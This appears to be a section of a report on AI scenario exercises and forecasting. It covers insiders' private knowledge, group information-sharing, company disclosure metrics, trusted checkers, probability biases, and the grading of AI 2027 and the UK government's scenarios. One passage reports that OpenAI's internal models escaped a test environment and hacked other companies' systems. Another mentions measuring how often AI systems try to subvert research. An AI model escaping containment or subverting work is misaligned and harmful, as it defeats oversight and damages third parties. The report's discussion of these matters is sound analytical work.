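Insiders may have four kinds of information, and each supports a different part of a scenario.

| Information | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model | What AI can already do | How fast later models will improve |
| Usage records | How much work staff hand to AI | Whether research goes faster as a result |
| Experimental results | Which methods still improve with more computing power | Whether they will keep improving at larger scales |
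| Knowledge of plans | When a company means to train or release its next model | Whether that model will work as hoped |

Companies can hold a model for some time before releasing it. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4. Charts of AI progress tend to miss unreleased models. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* points out that time horizons measured on public models leave out the best system a company may have internally.

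Experimental results can be just as hard to get. IFP, an American think tank, gives the example of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This method has driven much of AI's recent progress, but people outside the AI companies know little about how capability grows as developers use more of it.

Someone can be an insider on one subject and an outsider on another. An Anthropic engineer may know nothing about OpenAI's results, and a policy adviser at either company may never see a training log. Inside knowledge also goes out of date. If capability doubles every four months, someone who left a company a year ago last used a system one-eighth as capable as the current one, though they may still understand how the company does research better than most outsiders do.

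### How the gap affects a discussion

Outsiders reason from the systems they have used. Suppose an economist argues that AI loses track of any project longer than a week. A company researcher who has watched an unreleased model finish a longer project can only reply that the objection is out of date. If the other participants defer to the researcher, the scenario depends on a demonstration they haven't seen. If they discount the reply, the scenario may describe an older generation of AI.

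From the CSET workshop, Toner and colleagues report that an employee of a frontier company used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Readers can't tell how many of the environments were any good, or whether the models trained on them improved.

Even when a developer discloses a number, insiders and outsiders may disagree about what it means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is an outsider's response to Anthropic's claims about its Mythos model. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to raise productivity roughly ten times more than it had observed for overall progress to double, which means about 40 times if the observed gain was the fourfold figure in the title. The author guesses that speeding up the staff's work about five times would be enough,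 which would put a fourfold gain close to the threshold. The author also doubts the productivity figure and wants more credible measurements.

Much of the private evidence has dropped out by the time a group writes its conclusions, because authors need something to cite and insiders need permission to be cited. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton. Its main argument nevertheless cites published studies and figures that companies had chosen to release. Readers can check those sources, but they can't tell whether Pachocki or Clark knew of unpublished results that counted against the argument.

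### Hidden profiles

Groups neglect private information even when nobody has to keep it secret. Psychologists study this with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which the facts everyone knows favour one answer but the facts held by individual members favour a better one. Suppose six people all know the same four reasons to expect slow AI progress, and each also knows a different reason to expect fast progress. Each person knows four reasons for slow progress and only one for fast, and they will discover that the group has six reasons for fast progress only if they share what they know.

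*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies, covering 3,189 groups, of tasks in which some facts are given to every member and others only to some. Groups mentioned more of the shared information than of the unshared, by two standard deviations. Groups whose members held different facts were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had all the facts.

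Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If each person who knows a fact has a chance *p* of mentioning it, and *k* people know it, then

P(someone mentions it) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In a workshop of 12 where each person has a 30 per cent chance (*p*) of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that everyone knows comes up 99 per cent of the time, and one that only two insiders know comes up 51 per cent of the time. If worries about confidentiality cut the insiders' chance of mentioning it to 10 per cent each, it comes up only 19 per cent of the time.

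The meta-analysis also found that groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the unshared facts, and that this mattered more than how much of the discussion those facts took up. A facilitator should therefore try to have every private fact mentioned once before the group discusses any of them at length. Moving the discussion online is unlikely to help, since the means of communication made no difference.

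These experiments are easier for the group than a real AI exercise, because the researchers supply true private facts and members are free to share them. An AI insider may be mistaken or have a reason to exaggerate, and may not be allowed to answer a follow-up question. The research is good evidence that groups will overlook what insiders know, but it doesn't show how much a group should believe those insiders.

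### Why company and academic researchers disagree

The interviews by Field and colleagues show how hard it is to tell how inside knowledge affects someone's views. The team invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. It found seven of them by searching the literature, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and five were elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

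Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. The former company researchers had mixed views. Participants offered four explanations for the divide, and each suggests a different test.

| Explanation | What participants said | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
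| Better information | Company staff have watched AI improve at first hand and seen earlier objections fail | Give some academics supervised access to an unreleased model, and compare them with similar academics who don't get it |
| Commercial incentive | Companies depend on investors, which rewards exaggeration | Compare staff who own shares with staff in similar jobs who don't |
| Workplace culture | Company leaders encourage talk about self-improving AI, while academics risk ridicule or lost funding | Compare company staff who lack access to the newest models with outsiders who had similar views before |
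| Self-selection | People who already expect rapid progress join the companies | Record people's estimates before they take the job |

The interviews can't separate these explanations, because all four predict the same divide. Someone who joins a frontier company may get a newer model, shares and like-minded colleagues at the same time, and may have joined because they already expected rapid progress. Field and colleagues didn't measure which internal systems each participant had used, what they owned, or what they had believed before taking the job. The four former employees don't resolve this either, because they may have grown less confident after losing access or left because they had doubts.

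One participant, a professor from China, said that Chinese AI companies concentrate on applications and that people there mostly regard an intelligence explosion as impossible or years away. If he is right, working near unreleased models doesn't by itself make people expect explosive progress, which is slight evidence that better information isn't the whole explanation. But this is one professor's impression, and Chinese companies' internal models may have been less advanced.

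The team's classification method adds some doubt about the size of the divide. The first author developed the interview codes alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted participants into the categories shown in the charts. The sample prompt gave Claude each participant's type of employer. If the other prompts did too, Claude could have placed a borderline academic among the sceptics partly because academics are expected to be sceptical. Hiding the employer would have removed this risk with no downside.

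The first of the four tests is probably the most useful. If 20 academics agreed to take part, the organisers could choose ten at random to use an unreleased model for a month. If those ten changed their estimates more than the other ten did, that would be evidence that access matters, because their pay, colleagues and career choices would have stayed the same. However, companies have good reasons to refuse, and a test with 20 people would detect only a large effect.

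### What a newer model can explain

Access to a newer model explains only part of some differences between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts. Suppose a scenario depends on an AI system becoming 64 times as capable as the best public one, on some agreed scale, and capability doubles every four months. Reaching that threshold takes six doublings, so an outsider expects it in 24 months. An insider whose company has a model four months ahead of the public one starts one doubling closer and expects it in 20 months. If internal data also suggest that capability now doubles every three months, the insider expects it in 15 months.

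The general formula is

months to threshold = *d* × log₂(*G*/*L*)

where *d* is the doubling time in months, *G* is how many times more capable than the public system the threshold is, and *L* is how many times more capable the participant's own system is.

| Participant | Doublings left | Months per doubling | Months to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Insider with a newer model | 5 | 4 | 20 |
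| Outsider who accepts the faster trend | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Insider with a newer model and faster trend | 5 | 3 | 15 |

If the trend is unchanged, the newer model brings the forecast date forward only by its four-month lead. The other five months of the nine-month gap come from the faster trend. For a more distant threshold of 4,096 times, or 12 doublings, the outsider forecasts 48 months, the insider with only a newer model forecasts 44, and the insider who also expects three-month doublings forecasts 33. The newer model still accounts for four months of the gap, but the faster trend now accounts for 11.

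If an insider expects human-level AI in 2028 and an outsider expects it in 2040, the insider's access to a model that is a few months ahead explains very little of the difference. They may disagree about the rate of progress, how far there is to go, or whether progress will hit an obstacle. They may also have different thresholds for what counts as human-level. An organiser can ask the insider for a second estimate based only on public evidence. If that estimate is 2029, most of the disagreement doesn't come from secret information, and the group can discuss it openly. The second estimate will be rough, because the insider may find it hard to ignore what they know.

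The lead could grow if companies keep their best models internal for longer. The 25 researchers interviewed gave reasons for and against expecting this. In 12 interviews, they cited protecting a competitive advantage as a reason to keep research-capable models internal, and in ten they cited the shortage of computing power. They also cited financial pressure to release the models in ten interviews. If the lead grew to 12 months, the insider in the example would say 12 months rather than 20.

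Showing that progress has sped up is harder than showing that one model is better. Over six months, capability would grow to 2.8 times its starting level if it doubled every four months, and to four times if it doubled every three. A single model 40 per cent above the slower trend would therefore look much the same as a switch to the faster one. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model presents this problem. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of the model, raises the possibility that it did so well because it was unusually large, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. The analysis also warns that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its own internal benchmarks than to independent ones. According to IFP, Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as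 of August 2026.

The example also shows why insiders may hold back. If everyone agrees on the threshold and the doubling time, an insider who says 20 months instead of 24 reveals that the company's model is four months ahead. A careful employee will give the public answer of 24 months, and the organisers will record an agreement that doesn't exist. Asking insiders for a range, or for a date to the nearest year, makes an honest answer safer but less informative.

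### What companies could disclose

Better public data would reduce the need to take insiders' word. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues for such data on the grounds that public benchmarks measure what models can do, but only evidence from inside companies can show whether AI is speeding up its own development. Toner and colleagues list seven indicators that companies could report and mark those that look especially easy to collect or especially valuable.

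| Indicator | What it might show | Easy | Valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Money moving from staff to AI agents and computing power | | |
| Employment | Fewer junior engineers and more research scientists | | |
| Tasks given to AI | Larger tasks with less human review | | Yes |
| Tasks involved in research | Whether progress keeps creating new work for people | | |
| Gap between internal and public models | How long a company keeps its best system to itself | Yes | |
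| Pace of AI progress | Less computing power needed for the same training result | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers' impressions | Where AI still needs human help | Yes | Yes |

These indicators describe real work, which benchmarks can't, but they may change late. A company could stop relying on its engineers well before it stopped employing them. Some changes also have more than one possible cause. A widening gap between internal and public models might mean that AI has become valuable for research, or only that the company lacks the computing power to serve a large new model to customers.

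Toner and colleagues found that disclosure was patchy and almost entirely voluntary. Companies have little incentive to collect much of the relevant information, and some of it would help competitors. They may also release the figures that support a story they want investors to hear. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's transparency law did little to improve disclosure. Workshop participants disagreed about whether the law should require more disclosure. Some with government experience said that companies already shared information with officials informally, and that strict rules could give company lawyers more control over what staff say.

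In August 2026, IFP reported that companies still did not have to disclose the vast majority of this information. Neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to reveal that its internal models had escaped a test environment in July and hacked other companies' systems. A bill introduced in Congress that June would require reports on an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate AI research. IFP would keep publication of research metrics voluntary and use the law for risk management, incidents and whistleblowers.

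### The figures released in September 2026

Companies began to publish more. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. Anthropic's September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, gives the starting figure as under 1 per cent in February. Either way, the rise took about half a year. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work.

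AI's share of work can rise without AI replacing anyone. If people complete 100 projects and AI adds 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted, AI has done 26 per cent of the projects while people do as much as before. A reader's comment on the Redwood Research blog similarly objects to using the "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. An outsider judging Anthropic's 26 per cent figure would need to know how the company counted a unit of work and whether the total had grown.

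OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The two companies' figures describe different things, so they don't show which company has automated more of its research.

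*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that could make such comparisons easier. Some come from experiments, such as testing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Others come from staff surveys or company records, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems try to subvert research, and which actions AI may take without human approval. The metrics are most useful together. For example, computing power could take a larger share of research spending because AI is replacing staff or because chips have become more expensive, and data on staff numbers would help show which.

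One proposal is for governments to collect the more sensitive metrics in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. That protects companies only if enough of them take part. If two companies contribute and the published average is 50 per cent, a company whose own figure is 60 can work out that its rival's is 40. With four contributors, each company can work out only the average of the other three.

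Some of the missing data could help settle disputes in a scenario exercise. Chan, Winter and colleagues discuss a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. If *r* is below 1, diminishing returns slow progress. At 1, progress continues at the same pace, and above 1 it accelerates. Estimates from public data on three areas of AI research have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But the estimates are very uncertain, and improving them requires data on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running automated researchers.

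The same paper identifies a second unknown that companies could help resolve, which is whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion. If small experiments are enough, it might. A company's records of which small experiments predicted large-scale results would be direct evidence on this question. A participant who has seen those records may know more about it than the rest of the panel combined but be unable to say so.

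Outside evaluators working inside the companies could share some of this information with outsiders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to do the same. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring such evaluators, and compare them to the American nuclear regulator's inspectors. Scenario organisers will benefit only if the evaluators are allowed to publish what they learn or answer questions about it.

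### Handling claims that others can't check

The simplest remedy is to label every important claim by the evidence behind it. A claim is *public* if anyone can inspect the evidence, *privately checked* if an independent person has seen the evidence and confirmed the claim, and *unchecked* if the group has only the insider's word. Anthropic has published its 26 per cent figure, but readers can't inspect the work records behind it, so the figure stays unchecked until someone independent has examined them.

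Organisers can remove all the unchecked claims and see which conclusions still hold. Suppose a group concludes that AI will run most research at one company by 2028, but would not have done so without two remarks by the same employee. The employee may be right, but readers should know how much depends on those remarks. Because the newest evidence is usually the least checked, a version with only public claims will tend to describe AI as it was some months ago. Organisers should therefore publish both versions.

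Collecting private estimates before and after insiders speak shows how much the insiders influenced everyone else. In the earlier example, outsiders start at 24 months. If their median falls to 20, they have probably accepted that a newer model exists. If it falls to 15, they have probably accepted the faster trend as well. Anyone whose estimate changes should say what persuaded them, as in the Delphi method, and also give the claim's label. If most participants cite the same unchecked claim, the new consensus depends on one person's evidence.

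Organisers should also report insiders' and outsiders' estimates separately, as they would for people who expect fast and slow progress. Separate figures don't show which group is right, for the same reasons that the 25 interviews couldn't explain their divide. They can also reveal individual answers. If only two insiders took part, each could work out the other's answer from the published average. The organisers could combine the insiders' estimates with those from other workshops, or ask the insiders' permission before publishing.

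A *trusted checker*, an independent person whom a company allows to see its private evidence, can do more than any of these. Suppose outsiders think an insider's claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If company staff would make the claim 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 45 per cent of the time when it is false, hearing it from them raises the probability to only 67 per cent. If a checker would confirm the claim 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 5 per cent of the time when it is false, confirmation raises the probability from 50 to 95 per cent.

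METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to give METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff and managers about their use of AI at work and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

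That arrangement still lets a company withhold an inconvenient fact, but not rewrite the conclusion. METR could reduce the problem by reporting how many items each company refused to release. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have supplied the access and computing credits it needs, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Its findings also go out of date quickly. The assessment covered February and March and appeared on 19 May. If capability doubles every four months, the best internal models would have become roughly 1.3 times as capable between the end of March and publication.

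Few scenario organisers could negotiate access on that scale, but they may not need it. They could send a checker two or three written questions, such as whether a company's best internal model completes 40-hour software projects four times out of five, and ask for a yes, a no or a refusal. The company would have to agree to the wording beforehand, and the organisers should report refusals, because a company may be more willing to confirm good news. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog suggested another inexpensive approach, in which outsiders write a survey and companies give it to their staff. If several companies used the same questions, organisers could at least compare the answers.

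## Judging a finished scenario set and keeping it current

Most readers of a scenario set have only the published document to go by and no trusted checker, but they can still find many of its faults. Scenarios about AI also go out of date within months, so a reader has to ask both whether the set was well built and whether events have overtaken it.

### Tests a reader can apply

Abdelwahed and colleagues draw five criteria from the literature on scenario planning. Each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision at hand, and it should challenge what the organisation already expects. The scenarios should also differ in structure, not just be variations on one base case. "Plausible" here means only that a scenario could happen, which rules out very little, so readers need tests that a scenario set can fail.

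| Test | What the reader does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Takes two claims from different parts of a scenario and asks how both can hold | One claim removes something the other needs |
| Real differences | Lists what their organisation would do in each scenario | Two lists are nearly the same |
| Stated assumptions | Looks for what the authors held fixed in every scenario | Only a comparison of the scenarios reveals it |
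| Traceable evidence | Follows three important numbers to their original sources | The trail ends at another scenario set |
| Disclosed panel | Looks for names, or numbers by sector and outlook | Opinions belong to "experts" |
| Observable indicators | Finds a measurement that could count against each scenario within a year | No such measurement exists |

The UK's Open Frontier scenario illustrates the first test. Geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes computing power scarce, yet many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The Government Office for Science explains that scarcity pushes businesses towards models that need less computing power. But scarcity would also make it harder for newcomers to train a frontier system, so the reader should ask where they get their chips, especially if a department is counting on a competitive market.

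The office does well at stating assumptions, because it lists the limitations of its scenarios, including its assumed link between capability and adoption. It does less well on indicators, because it advises departments to ask what they would need to measure to see which future is approaching but leaves the choice to them. Hobbs and colleagues put numbers on every OECD scenario, such as software tasks of about four hours in the stalled one, so anyone can compare the scenarios with later measurements.

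### Why a detailed story seems likely

A scenario with six steps, each 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened, has a 26 per cent chance of coming true in full (0.8^6). Few readers do this calculation, and they are less likely to do it when the story is good, because each step seems to explain the next.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated the problem in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman called Linda, who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent chose it. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

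Professional forecasters did something similar. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned two groups of them, 115 people in total. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. They asked the other how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and US-Soviet relations would be completely suspended that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Adding a cause had made the suspension seem more than three times as likely. No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves, but a minister who reads only one scenario is in the same position.

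Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes this trade-off in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis is valuable even if it is unlikely. He and his co-authors tried to make the story as plausible as they could at their chosen level of detail.

An outcome can be likely even if a particular scenario leading to it is not. The six-step scenario has a 26 per cent chance. If the same outcome arrives by another route in half the futures where that scenario fails, the outcome has a 63 per cent chance (26 + half of 74). Rejecting one step is therefore no reason to dismiss the outcome, unless every route to it depends on that step.

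### Whether scenario exercises improve judgement

Working through scenarios can distort experts' probabilities as well as readers'. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) asked specialists on Canada and Japan to judge how likely several broad futures for those countries were, such as Quebec's secession, and had them work through more detailed scenarios. The futures excluded one another and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but after the exercise the experts' totals were well over that. The inflation was worst among open-minded experts who drew on many ideas and could see something convincing in almost every story, although they were usually Tetlock's better forecasters.

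The same thing could easily happen in an AI workshop. A participant starts by giving a 20 per cent chance to a serious loss of control by 2030 and an 80 per cent chance to avoiding one. She then reads four scenarios in which control fails in different ways and gives each 10 per cent. Her estimate for loss of control is now 40 per cent, but she still gives 80 per cent to avoiding it, for a total of 120. Dividing both figures by the total gives 33 and 67, but the rescaled figures don't show why her estimate rose. One of the scenarios may have revealed a danger she had overlooked, or the detail may simply have impressed her. The facilitator should show her the total and ask which estimate she wants to lower, and why.

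Experimental evidence also supports the use of scenarios. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, reports experiments in which scenarios led people to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which often helps because people's ranges are usually too narrow. He argued that the method uses one bias, the appeal of a detailed story, to counteract another, overconfidence. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, found in an experiment with management students that scenario planning made them less sensitive to the framing of a decision.

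These findings are compatible with Tetlock's. If imagining a future in detail makes it seem more likely, the exercise will help someone who has considered only one future and mislead someone who already takes ten futures seriously. An AI panel is likely to include both kinds of people. The nine experts interviewed for the OECD, for instance, already had low confidence in their predictions, so they had less overconfidence to correct. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the overall evidence that scenario planning counters tunnel vision and anchoring as mixed. Organisers who need probabilities should therefore collect them before anyone reads a scenario, and ask for a reason for any later rise.

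### Probabilities for scenarios that overlap

Some scenario authors refuse to give probabilities. Abdelwahed and colleagues treat every scenario in a set as equally plausible and do not rank them. This keeps unlikely but serious futures under consideration and avoids precise numbers that nobody can justify. Estimates about AI can also change quickly. Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND review of AGI forecasting, note that in a single year of the large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer. They advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as targets to optimise around.

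Readers weight scenarios even when no probabilities are given. A department that spends equal time on each of five scenarios is in effect giving each a 20 per cent chance, unless it is also allowing for differences in what is at stake. Stating the weights would at least let others argue with them.

Simply adding up the probabilities of scenarios that overlap, as the UK's do, counts some futures twice. In general,

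P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*)

If someone gives Augmented Growth a 50 per cent chance, Take-Off 30 per cent, and a future that counts as both 15 per cent, the chance of at least one is 65 per cent, not 80. Five scenarios can overlap in 26 combinations, and some futures belong to none of them. Forcing the five probabilities to add up to 100 per cent would hide both the overlaps and the gaps.

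A better approach is to assign probabilities to broad outcomes that can't overlap. The UK's three capability trajectories could be used this way if the organisers define them by a test in December 2030 and set the boundaries so that every result falls into exactly one trajectory. A forecaster could then estimate how likely a given consequence is under each trajectory. The figures here are invented.

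| Capability in December 2030 | Chance of this class | Chance of recession-level unemployment in this class | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | 35% | 5% | 1.75 points |
| AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | 45% | 30% | 13.5 points |
| AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | 20% | 70% | 14 points |
| Total | 100% | | 29.25% |

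A finance ministry can use the 29 per cent and see that it depends about equally on the middle and top classes. The detailed scenarios are for showing how each outcome might come about and what a policy would have to withstand, so they don't need probabilities of their own.

### How AI 2027 has fared

Unlike most AI scenarios, *AI 2027* contains enough dated predictions to grade. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Their method is to write a concrete trajectory, wait, check whether events are following roughly the same path, and then estimate how fast they are moving along it. A pace of 1 means progress is exactly on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as in the scenario.

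| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's margin over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. They thought the scenario was right that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, and more useful for coding than for personal errands. If the pace stayed at 65 per cent, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff,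 they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo compare their results with a survey whose respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. These two errors are therefore weak evidence about narratives as a method.

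A missed benchmark prediction doesn't necessarily imply a later date for advanced AI either. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But someone could expect scores to rise just as quickly and still give a late date, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of real ability.

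The team graded the scenario again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and put progress at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. They calculated that an AI that a leading company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 per cent of that pace, and in early 2028 at 60 per cent. They found that the section on coding automation in early 2026 had held up well, but the section on the middle of the year had not. There, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritises acquiring computing power, and the team thought they would have heard if this had happened.

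### The limits of grading oneself

The February grade depends heavily on how one averages the predictions. Grouping them by category first gives between 58 and 66 per cent, while averaging all 15 directly gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had mostly stayed on schedule, and they didn't want one subject to dominate the result. Their choice is reasonable, but it changes the forecast a good deal. An event that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would arrive in May 2028 at a pace of 65 per cent and around September 2027 at 84 per cent.

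The starting point can matter even more. The team tracked how much AI speeds up software work in AI research. A trial by METR, published after *AI 2027*, found that AI tools had slowed experienced developers down. The AI Futures Project told a reader that, in light of the trial, its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about where it had expected early 2025 to be. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a grader said this change of baseline was the main reason for a score of only 17 per cent on the measure.

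Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A scenario has AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.3 at the start and 1.6 at the end, an increase of 0.3. Later estimates put the true figures at 1.1 and 1.35. Measured from the original 1.3, the speed-up grew by only 0.05, or 17 per cent of the predicted increase. Measured from the corrected 1.1, it grew by 0.25, or 83 per cent. The first percentage shows how far reality is behind the scenario, and only the second measures how fast it is moving.

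A similar choice affected the time horizon, because a graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Progress in the horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model behind it. For the end of 2026, that model's trajectory gives a horizon of about three working weeks, while a trajectory from the team's newer model gives about a year. A system with a horizon of two months would be well ahead of the first trajectory and far behind the second, so the team should say now which one it will use.

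In August the team also removed the predictions for mid-2025 benchmark scores and late-2025 computing power from the evaluation. The benchmark predictions included one of the scenario's clearest misses, while the computing power predictions were mostly on schedule, so it isn't clear which way removing them moved the result. Because the two grades cover different predictions, the rise from 65 per cent to between 70 and 90 doesn't by itself show that AI sped up. The team's largest error was on public interest in AI, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They may be right, but questioning only the measures that went badly will gradually improve the score.

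From August, the forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival will no longer count against them if a government slows development. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating when coding would be automated gave him nearly the same answer. However, he had supplied the parameter guesses for all three, and the authors acknowledge in a note to the update that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

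Outsiders know about these problems because the team disclosed them, which few scenario teams have done. The remedy is for someone else to do the grading. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for another well-known AI narrative, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. It marks claims as wrong, open or pending, and withholds credit for some predictions that had attracted favourable headlines. One was AI revenue, which Aschenbrenner had sketched at about $100 billion a year. The most generous estimate from March 2026 put it at about $60 billion. Grades also need dates, because if revenue grew tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had for several years, $60 billion would become $100 billion in under three months.

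Sarma and colleagues want independent bodies to do this kind of work regularly for influential models of AI progress. These bodies would challenge the main assumptions, test how much the results depend on them, and compare predictions with outcomes. Scenario organisers could do much the same by naming an outside grader before publication and agreeing on the predictions, the weights and the source for each answer.

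### Why one accurate narrative does not validate a method

*AI 2027* attracted attention partly because of Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he published a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", that described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got nearly everything right, but lists some exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not happened.

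This result is impressive, but readers heard about it because it was accurate. Suppose 200 people each write a five-year narrative about AI. Twenty are skilled, and each of them has a 20 per cent chance of being mostly right. The other 180 each have a 2 per cent chance. On average, four skilled writers and 3.6 lucky ones will succeed. A writer whose narrative was mostly right therefore has about a 53 per cent chance of being skilled, up from 10 per cent before the result was known. That is a good reason to read their next narrative, but not to rely on it.

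It is also better evidence about the writer than about the method. Kokotajlo might have done as well with a list of forecasts instead of a story. Testing narratives as a method would require having similar people answer the same questions using different methods, then keeping all the results and grading them together.

A narrative's correct predictions may not be independent either. If AI progresses quickly, predictions about revenue, investment and coding tend to come true together, so ten correct predictions may reflect one good guess about speed. Some predictions are also easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that one passage in *AI 2027*, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. A grader can allow for easy predictions by comparing each one with what informed people expected at the time.

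### How the UK revised its scenarios

The UK's first scenario set aged quickly. The Government Office for Science developed it rapidly to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and warned that parts of it might soon be out of date. It replaced the set little more than a year after publishing it. According to METR figures cited by the Office, the 50 per cent time horizon for software rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase.

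For the new set, the office kept most of the critical uncertainties and rearranged them after peer review.

| 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Capability | Now includes limits on inputs such as computing power and data |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Distribution and model access | Constraints moved to capability |
| Safety | Security | New name |
| Level and distribution of use | Adoption | Effects on jobs moved out |
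| | Labour displacement | New, taken from level and distribution of use |
| Geopolitical context | Global cooperation | New name |

The most useful change separates how widely people use AI from what it does to their jobs. In the 2023 set, a single high score for use could describe an economy where AI helps most workers or one where it replaces them. In the new set, adoption is high in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but the displacement score is 2 in the first and 4 in the second.

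The scales also have a new starting point, so scores from the two sets aren't comparable. In the 2023 scenario AI Disappoints, which scores 1 for capability, AI has improved somewhat since the early 2020s but more slowly than many expected. The new set in effect leaves out that future, since even a score of 1 now describes AI well beyond the systems of 2026.

The office added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The 2023 set had no largely favourable scenario, because most of the experts consulted thought that good outcomes would require government action, which the scenarios left out. Augmented Growth scores 5 for both global cooperation and security, while no scenario in the 2023 set scored above 3 for cooperation.

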